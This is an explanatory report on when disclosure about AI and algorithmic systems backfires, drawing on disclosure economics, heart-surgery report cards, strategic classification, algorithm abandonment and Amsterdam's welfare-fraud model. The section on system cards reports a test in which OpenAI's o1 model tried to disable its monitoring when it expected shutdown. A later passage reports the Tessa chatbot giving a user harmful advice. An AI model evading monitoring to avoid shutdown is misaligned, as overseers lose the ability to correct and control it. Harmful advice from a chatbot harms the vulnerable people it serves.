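# When disclosure about AI systems backfires

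## What is disclosed about AI systems, and what is it meant to change?

Disclosure about an AI system means making information about it available to people outside the team that built or runs it. A company may publish its own safety tests, a law may require it to report accidents, or a journalist may obtain the scoring formula that a welfare office uses. The systems range from hand-written rules for allocating care hours to the large language models behind chatbots. People who ask for disclosure expect it to improve these systems because once a fault is known, people will object and the owner will fix it. Sometimes the owner instead drops the system, hides more, or changes only what outsiders measured. This report covers when that happens and when it leaves people worse off than if nothing had been disclosed.

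Suppose a town uses a program to decide applications for housing benefit. Each year 1,000 families who qualify for the money apply, and the program wrongly refuses 60 of them. The council pays for an audit, a structured test of the program against a stated standard, and publishes the result, which shows that most of the 60 are families whose earnings change from month to month. The council could now switch the program off and return the decisions to caseworkers. It could keep the program and commission no more audits. Or it could have the supplier adjust the program until families with irregular earnings do as well as everyone else, but leave a similar fault that affects families who have just moved house, a group the auditors never looked at. Readers of the audit couldn't predict which option the council would choose, or which would leave the fewest families without their money.

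### The ordinary case for disclosure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by a working group formed at the request of California's governor, sets out the usual argument for disclosure. It mainly concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. If outsiders can see how a developer works, they can expose malpractice and respond to it. Governments need the information to buy AI, write rules for it and enforce those rules, since they cannot inspect everything. Companies also have more to lose from cutting corners on safety when others can see them do it, which gives the whole industry a reason to improve. As a warning, the report cites the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections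 as speculative. AI developers also had much left to disclose. In a 2024 index cited in the report, 14 major developers scored on average 34 percent for openness about training data, 31 percent for risk mitigation and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use.

Disclosure may bring some benefit before anyone outside the organisation reads it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that having to reveal information gives organisations a reason to understand and check their own automated systems. Similarly, when American law required chief executives to sign their companies' reports on toxic releases, some said they had focused on the total amount released for the first time, according to *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies in various fields.

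Bommasani and colleagues call openness a means to accountability rather than a good in itself, and say it usually needs independent checking to work. They also take up the complaint of "transparency washing", that campaigns for disclosure can absorb everyone's effort while nothing else changes. Evidence for this complaint would show that disclosure achieves nothing, which is not enough to establish the stronger claim that it can do harm.

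### What comes out, from whom, and to whom

An audit finding shows how large a fault is, but not necessarily what caused it. With the source code or decision rules, an applicant's lawyer can work through a single refusal step by step. Test results describe a model under conditions the tester chose, while incident reports describe harm in actual use, which tests may have missed. Details of a security flaw are as useful to attackers as to the people who could fix it, so Bommasani and colleagues want those who can fix a flaw to hear of it before everyone else.

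Disclosures about training data can easily miss their purpose. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted work. A novelist who wants to know whether her own book was included learns almost nothing from a "yes". She needs what Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call membership access, a way to submit a document and learn whether it is in the dataset. They call the distance between what a law is meant to achieve and the facts it makes developers publish a "specification gap".

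It also matters whether disclosure is voluntary. Developers that publish by choice can decide what to leave out, and Fung and colleagues observe that organisations tend to volunteer good news, so legal duties mostly force out the bad. Such duties are growing. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws for the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI. The laws cover transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for assessing and responding to severe risks. California's law, SB 53, is partly a way of gathering evidence for later rules. As GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it, companies disclose what they know about risks, and government bodies get the power to check.

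Other disclosures come from researchers, journalists and leakers, who are independent of the developer but usually have less access to information. Employees have more access, but they take some risk by disclosing what they know. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower protections focus on breaches of the law, while a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

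The effect of disclosure also depends on its audience. A regulator can demand more documents, and a vetted researcher with access can rerun a test. An ordinary user can stop using the product, but a benefits claimant cannot do even that. More detail does not help everyone. *Update Opacity* (2026) counts information overload as a transparency failure in its own right, especially for experts under time pressure, and recommends short, usable notices inside the tools that front-line staff already have open. For the public, organising into groups seems to matter more than literacy. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of freedom-of-information requests, which are opaque to many individual citizens but quite useful to a committed group that knows what it is looking for.

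### Model cards and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release every model with a one- or two-page record called a model card. They objected that people learned where models failed only by encountering the failures in use, as the graduate student Joy Buolamwini did when commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. A card states who made the model and when, what it is for, and what it should not be used for. It also describes the training and test data, the performance measures, and any ethical considerations and caveats. The main part is a set of test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, because a model can do well for women on average and for dark-skinned people on average but badly for dark-skinned women.

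"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a card for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual". By version 5, after the developers had worked on the problem, performance was more even. Disclosure should lead to this sort of repair, but here users had already run into the fault, and the card came after the repair. The card also has a warning that the test sentences were artificial, made by swapping identity words into templates, and covered only a small set of very specific comments.

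A system card does the same job for a product built on a model. OpenAI's card for its o1 model, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, describes a test in which the model had evidence that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. It tried to disable the monitoring in 5 percent of cases. But card authors aren't obliged to be this candid, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

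### From publication to repair

Fung and colleagues studied laws that make organisations publish particular facts for a particular purpose, such as cleaner kitchens or less pollution. In their account, publication achieves that purpose only if people come across the information, understand it and change what they do. The organisation must then notice the change, understand the reason for it, and improve what the law was meant to improve. Their most successful example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade from A to C in the window since 1998. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

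Few disclosures appear where people make the decisions they are meant to inform. Figures on factory pollution are kept in databases that home buyers do not open while choosing a house. Employers must post safety sheets for hazardous chemicals in the workplace, but one study found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents. Journalists also misread the pollution figures, treating pounds of emissions as a ranking of danger to health, and so named the wrong factories as the worst.

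Even a perfect understanding of a disclosure is no use to someone without a choice. A worker who understands every line of the safety sheet may still find it daunting to change jobs or argue with the manager. Shen and colleagues see the same difficulty in AI. If every capable model was trained on as much of the internet as its developer could collect, a customer who objects to the practice has no alternative. The town's claimants have no alternative either, since there is only one housing office.

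Disclosure may still help people who cannot choose a different office if somebody else will act on it for them. American banks must publish data on their mortgage lending. Few borrowers look at it, but community groups and regulators do, and bank executives become very attentive to those groups and regulators when they want to merge with another bank. Fung and colleagues rate this policy among the most effective they examined. It is probably a better model for public-sector AI than a notice in a restaurant window, because pressure on public bodies has to come through councillors, courts and campaigners.

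The cycle can fail just as easily on the discloser's side. A food company may blame a rival's advertising for falling cereal sales when shoppers are responding to the sugar content on the label. Carmakers cannot respond quickly to a bad safety rating because their design cycles last three or four years. A discloser that understands the pressure may also improve only its reported figures. Research on pollution reporting suggests that some companies cut their figures by changing how they estimated them.

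All this assumes that the published information will be true, which Shen and colleagues doubt. "Nutrition facts" for AI are usually modeled on food labels, and when the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, the labels on 48 percent of products gave the wrong vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped checking random samples. Training data is even harder to check, because an outsider with access only to the finished model often cannot tell whether a given source was used to train it.

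Fung and colleagues rated the eight American disclosure policies that had enough research behind them, and judged three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. They based these ratings on other people's studies, and none of the policies concerned AI. The ratings still suggest that disclosure works best where the information fits into decisions that both disclosers and recipients were already making.

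### When the outcome is worse

When the cycle breaks, usually nothing changes. For example, no one reads the audit, and the program refuses another 60 families next year. A disclosure backfires only when the outcome is worse than it would probably have been without it.

American food law provides a clear example. From January 2023, manufacturers had to list sesame as an allergen and keep it out of contact with products that did not list it. Many bakers found it simpler and cheaper to add a little sesame flour and declare it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New label law has unintended effect* (2022). Olive Garden did this with its breadsticks, and Wendy's and Chick-fil-A with their buns. Labels became clearer, but people with the allergy had fewer foods they could eat. The law's role is hard to dispute, since bakers themselves cited the risk of cross-contamination and it is difficult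 to think of another reason to add sesame flour to buns that had previously contained none.

Suppose that without the audit, the town's program would have kept wrongly refusing 60 families a year. If the caseworkers who replace it wrongly refuse 40, the audit has helped 20 families a year, even though nobody improved the program. If they wrongly refuse 100, the audit has cost another 40 families a year their money. The caseworkers are the comparator, meaning whatever would take the system's place, and their errors count as much as the program's. The year before the audit isn't always the right baseline. If a lawsuit was about to force a repair that would have cut wrongful refusals to 20, handing the work to caseworkers who wrongly refuse 40 leaves 20 more families a year without the money.

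The harm from secrecy is harder to measure. If the council keeps the program but stops auditing it, this year's figure stays at 60, and the harm comes only with the next fault, which an audit would have caught.

Adjusting the program only for families with irregular earnings is a narrow fix: it does help them, and it does nothing for the families who have moved house. That is a disappointment and still an improvement, unless the council takes the better score as proof that all is well and cancels a wider repair. A cosmetic fix improves the score and helps no one, as when the supplier has the program mark doubtful cases "pending" instead of "refused". (In some formal models of disclosure, true information makes an outcome worse even when everyone understands it.)

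Abandonment differs from either kind of fix because it raises the question of whether the system should exist at all. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a decision, by those with authority over a system, to stop developing or using it because of its actual or potential harms. That may well be the right decision, so not every abandoned system should be counted as a loss. In Arkansas, a new algorithm sharply cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. One of them, whose cut no official could explain, asked the state to turn the algorithm off and return to assessment by humans. The state resisted, and dropped the algorithm three years later, after a court had invalidated it.

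### What a case can establish

Much of the evidence about these responses consists of cases, which rarely show what caused what. Johnson and colleagues examined 40 algorithms that critics wanted abandoned, 24 of which had been abandoned by the time they wrote. The researchers searched incident databases and the web, asked experts, and kept cases with enough public documents to build a timeline, stopping when further cases added nothing new. This is a sensible way to learn how campaigns unfold, but it cannot show how often they succeed, so the 24 cases do not imply a 60 percent success rate. The sample misses owners who quietly repair a fault soon after an audit and so never face a campaign, as well as disclosures that nobody reads.

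The owners' motives are also hard to establish. The researchers had only public sources, and they suspect that shareholder pressure or poor financial forecasts led to some decisions that owners explained differently. A company that already wants to end an unprofitable product may welcome a principled reason to do so, in which case the published finding changed little beyond how the company explained its decision.

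The restaurant grades allow firmer conclusions because they covered thousands of businesses from a known date, and because restaurant owners can't make hospital admissions look better than they are. No such comparison is possible with one town and one audit, and the council's stated reason for switching the program off may be the only evidence available.

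## How can true information make an outcome worse?

The economic models in which true, well-understood information does harm grew out of the contrasting result that, under ideal conditions, no law is needed to make a firm disclose its faults. This is because staying silent hurts the firm as much as admitting the worst.

### Why silence should give a firm away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and may leave the label blank, but may not lie. A buyer who sees a blank label can work out that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller can foresee this, so he may as well write the true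 number. Grossman found that the seller couldn't mislead the buyer even if they would never meet again, which is when he has the strongest reason to try.

The same logic can lead almost everyone in a population to disclose. Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more show employers their grades. Employers will assume that the rest average 2.9, so every student between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing their grades. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 have the same reason to show theirs. This continues until only the student with the lowest grades has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling.

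Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), notes that if the result held in practice, a law requiring firms to disclose would add expense and no information. The conditions it lists for the result include that disclosure costs nothing, that quality runs along a single scale, and that buyers know the range of quality on offer and draw the right conclusion about firms that stay quiet. Few markets meet all of these conditions.

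Even a small cost of publishing results lets some firms hide their quality. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the price equals the quality buyers expect. If publishing a result costs 0.1, a firm with quality 0.2 keeps 0.1 by publishing. If all firms below 0.2 withhold their results, buyers also pay those firms 0.1, their average quality, so the worst fifth of firms have no reason to publish.

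Buyers may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which one player knew a fact and chose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The players who withheld bad news did so because they expected it to work, and on average they had judged the receivers accurately.

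Even perfectly rational buyers can't be sure that silence means bad news if they can't tell whether the firm knows anything. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. His answer, in Smith's account, is that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them.

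Suppose again that quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, and that half of all firms have tested their product while the other half have not. Publishing is free. Tested firms publish if their quality is above some cut-off T and otherwise stay silent. The silent group therefore contains two kinds of firm:

- the untested firms, which are half of the total and have an average quality of 1/2;
- the tested firms below T, which are T/2 of the total and have an average quality of T/2.

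The average quality of the silent group is (1/4 + T²/4) divided by (1/2 + T/2), which simplifies to (1 + T²)/(2 + 2T). A firm exactly at the cut-off earns T by publishing and the silent group's average by staying silent. These two amounts must be equal, so T² + 2T = 1 and T is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Buyers therefore value every silent firm at 0.41. This benefits the silent firms that have tested, whose true quality averages only 0.21, and hurts the untested firms, whose quality averages 0.5 and who cannot prove that they have no result to hide. The cut-off falls as testing becomes more common. If only one firm in ten is untested, it drops to 0.24, because a silent firm is more likely to be hiding a poor result. If every firm has tested and buyers know it, unravelling is complete again.

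So the model predicts that published results will be better than unpublished ones, and that firms will volunteer more bad news once outsiders know a test took place. Smith thinks the model fits drug trials, whose results arrive at times investors cannot predict. It may also fit AI, since an outsider who finds no published result for a danger often cannot tell whether the system failed the test or nobody ran it.

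The model explains some other cases less well. Companies often black out parts of contracts that they must file with regulators. They plainly know what they are hiding, so Smith attributes the redactions to what publishing would cost them. He also cites research finding that managers forecast bad news more often than these models can explain. The managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if they say nothing.

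However, fear of lawsuits can also reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who owes the buyer damages if he withholds what he knew about an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages rise or when he becomes more likely to be caught. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset they know little about, which makes silence more profitable.

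### When it pays not to look

So far we have assumed that the firms' knowledge is fixed. In practice, someone decides whether to run a test, and having to publish the result can change that decision.

Suppose a test costs a company 1. There is a 0.2 chance that its product has a flaw, and finding the flaw early saves the company 10. The test therefore saves 2 on average, for an expected gain of 1. Now suppose a law requires the company to publish any bad result, and the publicity would cost it a further 8. This reduces the expected gain by 1.6, so testing now loses the company 0.6 on average and it doesn't test. The public learns nothing, and any flaw that the company would have found and repaired in private stays in the product.

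This result depends on the numbers in the example. The test would be worthwhile at any publicity cost below 5. It would also be worthwhile at a publicity cost of 8 if a clean result were worth more than 0.75 to the company, perhaps because customers trusted it more. But the owner of a system may not bear all the harm that a flaw causes. If early repair saves the company only 7, with the rest of the benefit going to other people, a publicity cost of just over 2 is enough to deter the company from testing.

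Polinsky and Shavell (2010) worked out a fuller version in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes, at a cost that varies between firms. Consumers know the general range of harm but cannot see whether a firm has tested. Firms cannot lie about their results, and if disclosure is mandatory, the state can find out whether a firm has a result.

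A duty to disclose weakens the incentive to test in two ways. A firm that tests can no longer hide a bad result, and a firm that does not test no longer falls under suspicion, because consumers now take its silence to mean it has nothing to report. In the earlier example, an untested firm sells at 0.41 without a duty, while a firm that tests and hides any result below that level sells at 0.59 on average, so testing is worth 0.17. Under a duty, a tested firm sells at its true quality, which averages 0.5, and an untested firm also sells at 0.5, so testing is worth nothing.

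In Polinsky and Shavell's model, learning a product's risk is still worth something to a firm that must disclose it, because the firm can set a more profitable price. But it is always worth less than it would be without the duty to disclose. Matthews and Postlewaite studied the problem in 1985 for free tests. Even these can be unattractive if the firm must publish the result and can remain ignorant without raising suspicion.

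Polinsky and Shavell found that a duty to disclose can leave society better or worse off. A duty gives consumers the bad results that firms already have and protects untested firms from unfair suspicion. Without a duty, more firms test, and some discover that their products are safer than people assumed. Consumers who would have avoided those products can then buy them. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for which effect is larger, and they offer no data on how often firms avoid testing.

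Their model also leaves out repair. Consumers in the model use test results only to decide what to buy, but an AI developer can use them to fix the system before anyone is hurt. A disclosure duty that stops a test may therefore do more harm than the model suggests.

Liability rules can change the result. If firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless, consumers in the model know they will be compensated and no longer need the information. A duty to disclose then has no effect on testing. If firms pay only when they were careless, they take just enough care to avoid paying, and the original problem returns. Both conclusions assume that courts work perfectly and that money can make up for the harm. These assumptions are doubtful for a family that has lost its housing benefit.

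One remedy is to require firms to test their products as well as publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could fully control testing, it should make firms publish everything they find, but they doubt that regulators know enough to control testing that well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic.

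A company that chooses its own test can also limit what buyers learn. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) predicts that sellers will mostly choose simple pass/fail tests, which give buyers less information than a detailed score.

If the theory is right, companies should run fewer tests once a law requires them to publish the results, with the largest drop in tests likely to bring bad news. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. This is hard to check because a test that nobody ran leaves no record. A researcher would need to know how much testing companies did in private before the law, when they didn't have to disclose it.

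### Effort moves to what people count

A published figure can also change how people divide their time. Suppose a housing office publishes how quickly each caseworker answers applications but not how many answers are wrong. A caseworker has ten spare hours a week. The first five hours she spends on answering faster help 10 families, and the next five help only 4 more. The same is true of hours spent checking for mistakes. She helps 20 families if she splits her time equally, but only 14 if she spends it all on speed, even though that improves her published figure.

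*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the general theory of this problem. It models a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest, so an employer may prefer to pay a fixed wage even when a good, objective measure of output exists and workers would respond strongly to a bonus.

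The argument assumes that time spent on one task leaves less for another. If publication makes the caseworker work harder overall, or if the same change improves both speed and accuracy, nobody need lose. What one should observe when the theory applies is an improvement in the published figure alongside a decline in something that nobody publishes. To find the decline, a researcher has to measure the unpublished part independently. (The same incentive can lead developers to repair only the faults that an audit measured.)

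*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined public "report cards" on heart surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The report cards adjusted for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could still have reasons to avoid the sickest. A surgeon may see dangers in a patient that the adjustment misses. A weak surgeon can look as good as a strong one by operating on people who would do well with either. And because each surgeon's figures are based on few operations, a couple of unlucky deaths could ruin a reputation.

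Surveys suggested that this was happening. In one, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Studies of New York's hospital data had found dramatic improvements in care, but they looked only at patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest people, the death rate among the rest will fall even if no surgeon improves.

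Dranove and colleagues therefore followed everyone who might have needed the operation, using records of nearly 1.8 million heart attack patients between 1987 and 1994 from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Heart attack patients usually go to the nearest hospital that will take them, so surgeons have little influence over who enters this group. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of national trends, such as the spread of bypass surgery to healthier people.

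Hospital spending on patients in the previous year served as a measure of how ill they were. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7 percent for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania, while it barely changed for those in other states. For heart attack patients as a whole, it rose by similar amounts in the two states and elsewhere. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania had evidently begun to operate on healthier people, though heart patients as a whole had not become healthier.

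The results differed sharply between patients. Heart attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before received more bypass operations and had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. For those who had been in hospital, a group of roughly three in ten, the picture was much worse:

| Outcome for sicker patients within a year | Usual rate | Estimated effect of report cards |
|---|---|---|
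| Readmission for heart failure | 9.4% | up by about 2 percentage points |
| Another heart attack | 5.5% | up by about half a point |
| Angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery | 8.8% | down by 1.5 to 1.7 points |

In one version of the analysis, the death rate among sicker patients rose by 0.8 percentage points, but the other version showed no clear effect. Hospital spending rose for both healthier and sicker patients. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, as earlier researchers had, they also found that the death rate fell by about one percentage point. So the published figure improved even though, in one version of the analysis, the patients it was meant to protect did worse.

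The report cards did some good, because they led more severely ill patients to go to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. But Dranove and colleagues judged that, on balance, patients and society were worse off. They still found harm to sicker patients when they compared New York and Pennsylvania only with three neighbouring states, although the estimated rise in spending became too uncertain to rely on.

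This is some of the best evidence that accurate public information can backfire, because it compares what happened with a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without the report cards. It has two main weaknesses. Only two states introduced these report cards, so some other change in those states alone could explain part of the difference. The data also cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues caution that in the longer run better surgeons might attract more patients or hospitals might improve.

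The design applies directly to AI. If the housing office published its program's error rate, it could lower that rate by steering families with complicated lives away from applying. An auditor would have to follow every eligible family in the town to see that the program had not improved, because completed applications alone would show a lower error rate.

### When applicants learn the rule

Just as surgeons responded to a measure of their own work, people judged by an automated system can respond to it if they know how it judges them. Owners of these systems often give this as a reason for secrecy, arguing that people will game a rule once it is published.

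*Strategic Classification* (2015) describes the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first by publishing a rule that sorts people into accepted and rejected, and cannot change it afterwards. Contestant sees the rule and can then spend money or effort to change the features the rule uses. Jury knows how much each change would require, so it can choose a rule that accounts for Contestant's response.

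A hypothetical lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 60. Before it publishes this rule, people at or above 60 repay their loans and people below do not. Applicants can buy extra points for $10 each, say by following an adviser's tricks, without becoming more likely to repay. A loan is worth $100 to each of them, so they will buy up to ten points. Once the lender publishes the rule, everyone who started with a score of 50 or more can get a loan, and the lender loses money on those who started below 60.

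A lender that foresees this will publish a threshold of 70 instead. Someone who starts at 59 would have to spend $110 to reach it, which is more than the loan is worth, while someone who starts at 60 can just afford to. The lender's decisions are accurate again, but good borrowers who started between 60 and 69 have each spent between $10 and $100 on meaningless points.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) concerns this burden on the people being judged. The rule that is best for the institution can cost them a lot, and some groups may find it harder to adapt than others. If each point costs $20 for people without access to cheap advice, they can afford only five. Good borrowers in that group who start between 60 and 64 no longer get a loan, although nothing about them has changed.

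Both papers assume that people change their features without changing what the features are supposed to measure. Under that assumption, scores should bunch just above a published threshold, and a given score should become a worse guide to repayment after publication. But if applicants respond by paying off debts, their scores may rise because they have become safer borrowers. Scores could bunch in either case, so a researcher would also have to check whether the people just above the threshold repay.

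In *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026), data scientist Eli Talbert argues that the risk of gaming should limit disclosure when three conditions hold: the people judged have strong incentives to work against the system, they are technically able to infer how their inputs affect its decisions, and what the system measures differs from what it is meant to achieve. In those cases, he would share the system's details with regulators, auditors and vetted researchers, but not with the people it judges. His examples are credit scores and internet search rankings, both of which have given rise to industries that improve the score or ranking without improving the borrower or the web page.

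Talbert concedes that people find it harder to challenge a decision if they do not know how the system reached it. He would still tell them that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and would give them a way to appeal. He answers the objection that regulators may fail to act by proposing to strengthen them with independent auditors and compulsory reports of bad outcomes.

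His examples support his case less than they seem to, because the industries he describes grew as people came to understand the scoring systems, not because laws made companies publish their formulas. Secrecy may therefore do little to prevent gaming by people who can pay for expert advice, while keeping everyone else from learning how the systems work.

The law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that nobody should accept a system owner's fear that people will game the system at face value. Public bodies and many companies make decisions on society's behalf, but they also have their own interests. Secrecy can stop applicants from cheating, but it can just as easily hide a biased or badly designed system. New York City officials, for instance, cite both trade secrets and gaming as reasons not to disclose how the school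 admissions lottery works, although part of the process uses random numbers.

In their account, disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only when the system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it should measure, the disclosure concerns features people can change, changing them is worth the expense, and the change makes people look more eligible without making them so. Applicants cannot change their age, their criminal record, or the data a developer used to train the system. When a model combines many variables in complicated ways, applicants may not know which changes would help.

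The last condition matters most for the town's housing program. Suppose the council reveals that the program averages earnings over the previous three months. One family puts off extra shifts until after it has applied, and receives money it should not have. Another realises that one unusually good month has raised its average, and sends in older payslips to correct the mistake. Both families used the published rule to their advantage, but only the first gamed it. If the council counts both as gaming, it will overestimate the harm from disclosure and overlook the benefit of letting families correct mistakes.

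Systems that rely on poor proxies for what they are meant to measure are the easiest to game. They are also the systems that owners have most reason to hide and the public has most reason to examine. An owner's fear of gaming can therefore be sincere and also a convenient reason for secrecy. The formal models do not show how often that fear is justified, and their predictions vary. Cofone and Strandburg cite two studies in which publishing a system's workings could make its predictions more accurate, despite people's attempts to exploit it.

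Both sides would let auditors see details that applicants could exploit, so they disagree less in practice than it appears. They differ over error rates. Talbert wants organisations to report large differences between groups to regulators but not to the public. Cofone and Strandburg consider error rates safe to disclose, and would use suspicious patterns in them to make the program's owner justify any further secrecy. Their position seems stronger, because knowing that the program wrongly refuses 6 percent of eligible families would not help an applicant cheat.

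## When does a published finding end a system, and is the replacement better?

Once residents know that the housing program wrongly refuses 6 percent of eligible families, some will want the council to switch it off. That would help only if the caseworkers who took over made fewer or less serious mistakes, and public bodies rarely measure whether they do.

### How campaigns against an algorithm end

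The 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied tended to go through the same six phases, though not always in order, and some skipped a few. The first phase is discovery, when outsiders learn that a system exists or does harm. In the diagnosis phase, they gather evidence by testing the system's outputs or finding out who designed it and why. They share the evidence with a wider public in the dissemination phase. In the dialogue that follows, the owner may deny the problem, admit it or say nothing for years. The fifth phase is a decision to repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it. The last phase, death, covers what happens afterwards to the system and to the people it was used to judge.

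Pittsburgh tested a crime-prediction algorithm for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University then used a records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the affected neighbourhoods, and the city later abandoned the algorithm. Events moved faster at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity that had dismissed its helpline staff and offered a chatbot called Tessa. When a user posted on Instagram that Tessa had given her harmful advice, a vice-president accused her of lying. The vice-president took the comment back after other users objected, and the charity dropped the chatbot.

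Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, often after trying to repair it. Courts also ended several systems, but this took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before they secured a settlement.

Johnson and colleagues identified seven factors that affected whether an owner gave up a system, and how soon. Owners gave up consumer products sooner than systems that officials use on people who may not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to drop than algorithms that other procedures depended on. It helped critics if the owner had announced the system before using it, if outsiders could test it, and if the press or a viral post drew attention to the criticism. It also helped if critics could find a plain statement of the system's purpose to attack, and if regulators or lawmakers were willing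 to act.

The seven factors do not include whether the replacement would make fewer mistakes. An owner may therefore drop a fairly harmless chatbot within days but keep a damaging benefits algorithm for years because the office can no longer work without it. These factors are best read as hypotheses, however, because they come from comparing fast and slow cases in a hand-picked group, without a statistical test. For example, press coverage may speed up abandonment, or journalists may pick the most damaging systems, which owners would have dropped anyway.

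*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is a larger collection that covers only public bodies. It examines 61 projects that governments had cancelled in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022). The team wrote in The MJ, a British magazine for local government, that the reasons for cancelling varied and overlapped, and that some officials had found their systems less useful than they expected. An official who is already disappointed with a system has little reason to defend it against a bad audit. Because the collection includes only paused or cancelled projects, it cannot show how often similar criticism led to a repair.

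### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a system it hoped would be fairer than its own staff. Caseworkers read each benefits application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and they can delay money that people badly need. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. It predicted that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

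The designers took many precautions. They chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and had it score each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

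The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables but still distrusted the plan. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

To test for bias, the city first had to decide what would count as fair. It compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall equally. Other definitions were available, and they gave different answers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the newsroom's methods, includes these figures for the first version of the model:

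| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

On the city's measure, in the second row, the model was biased against foreigners. The third row suggests it was biased against Dutch applicants, since flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. When one group really does have more applications that need investigating, reducing the gap on one of these measures tends to widen it on another. The same conflict arose in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts.

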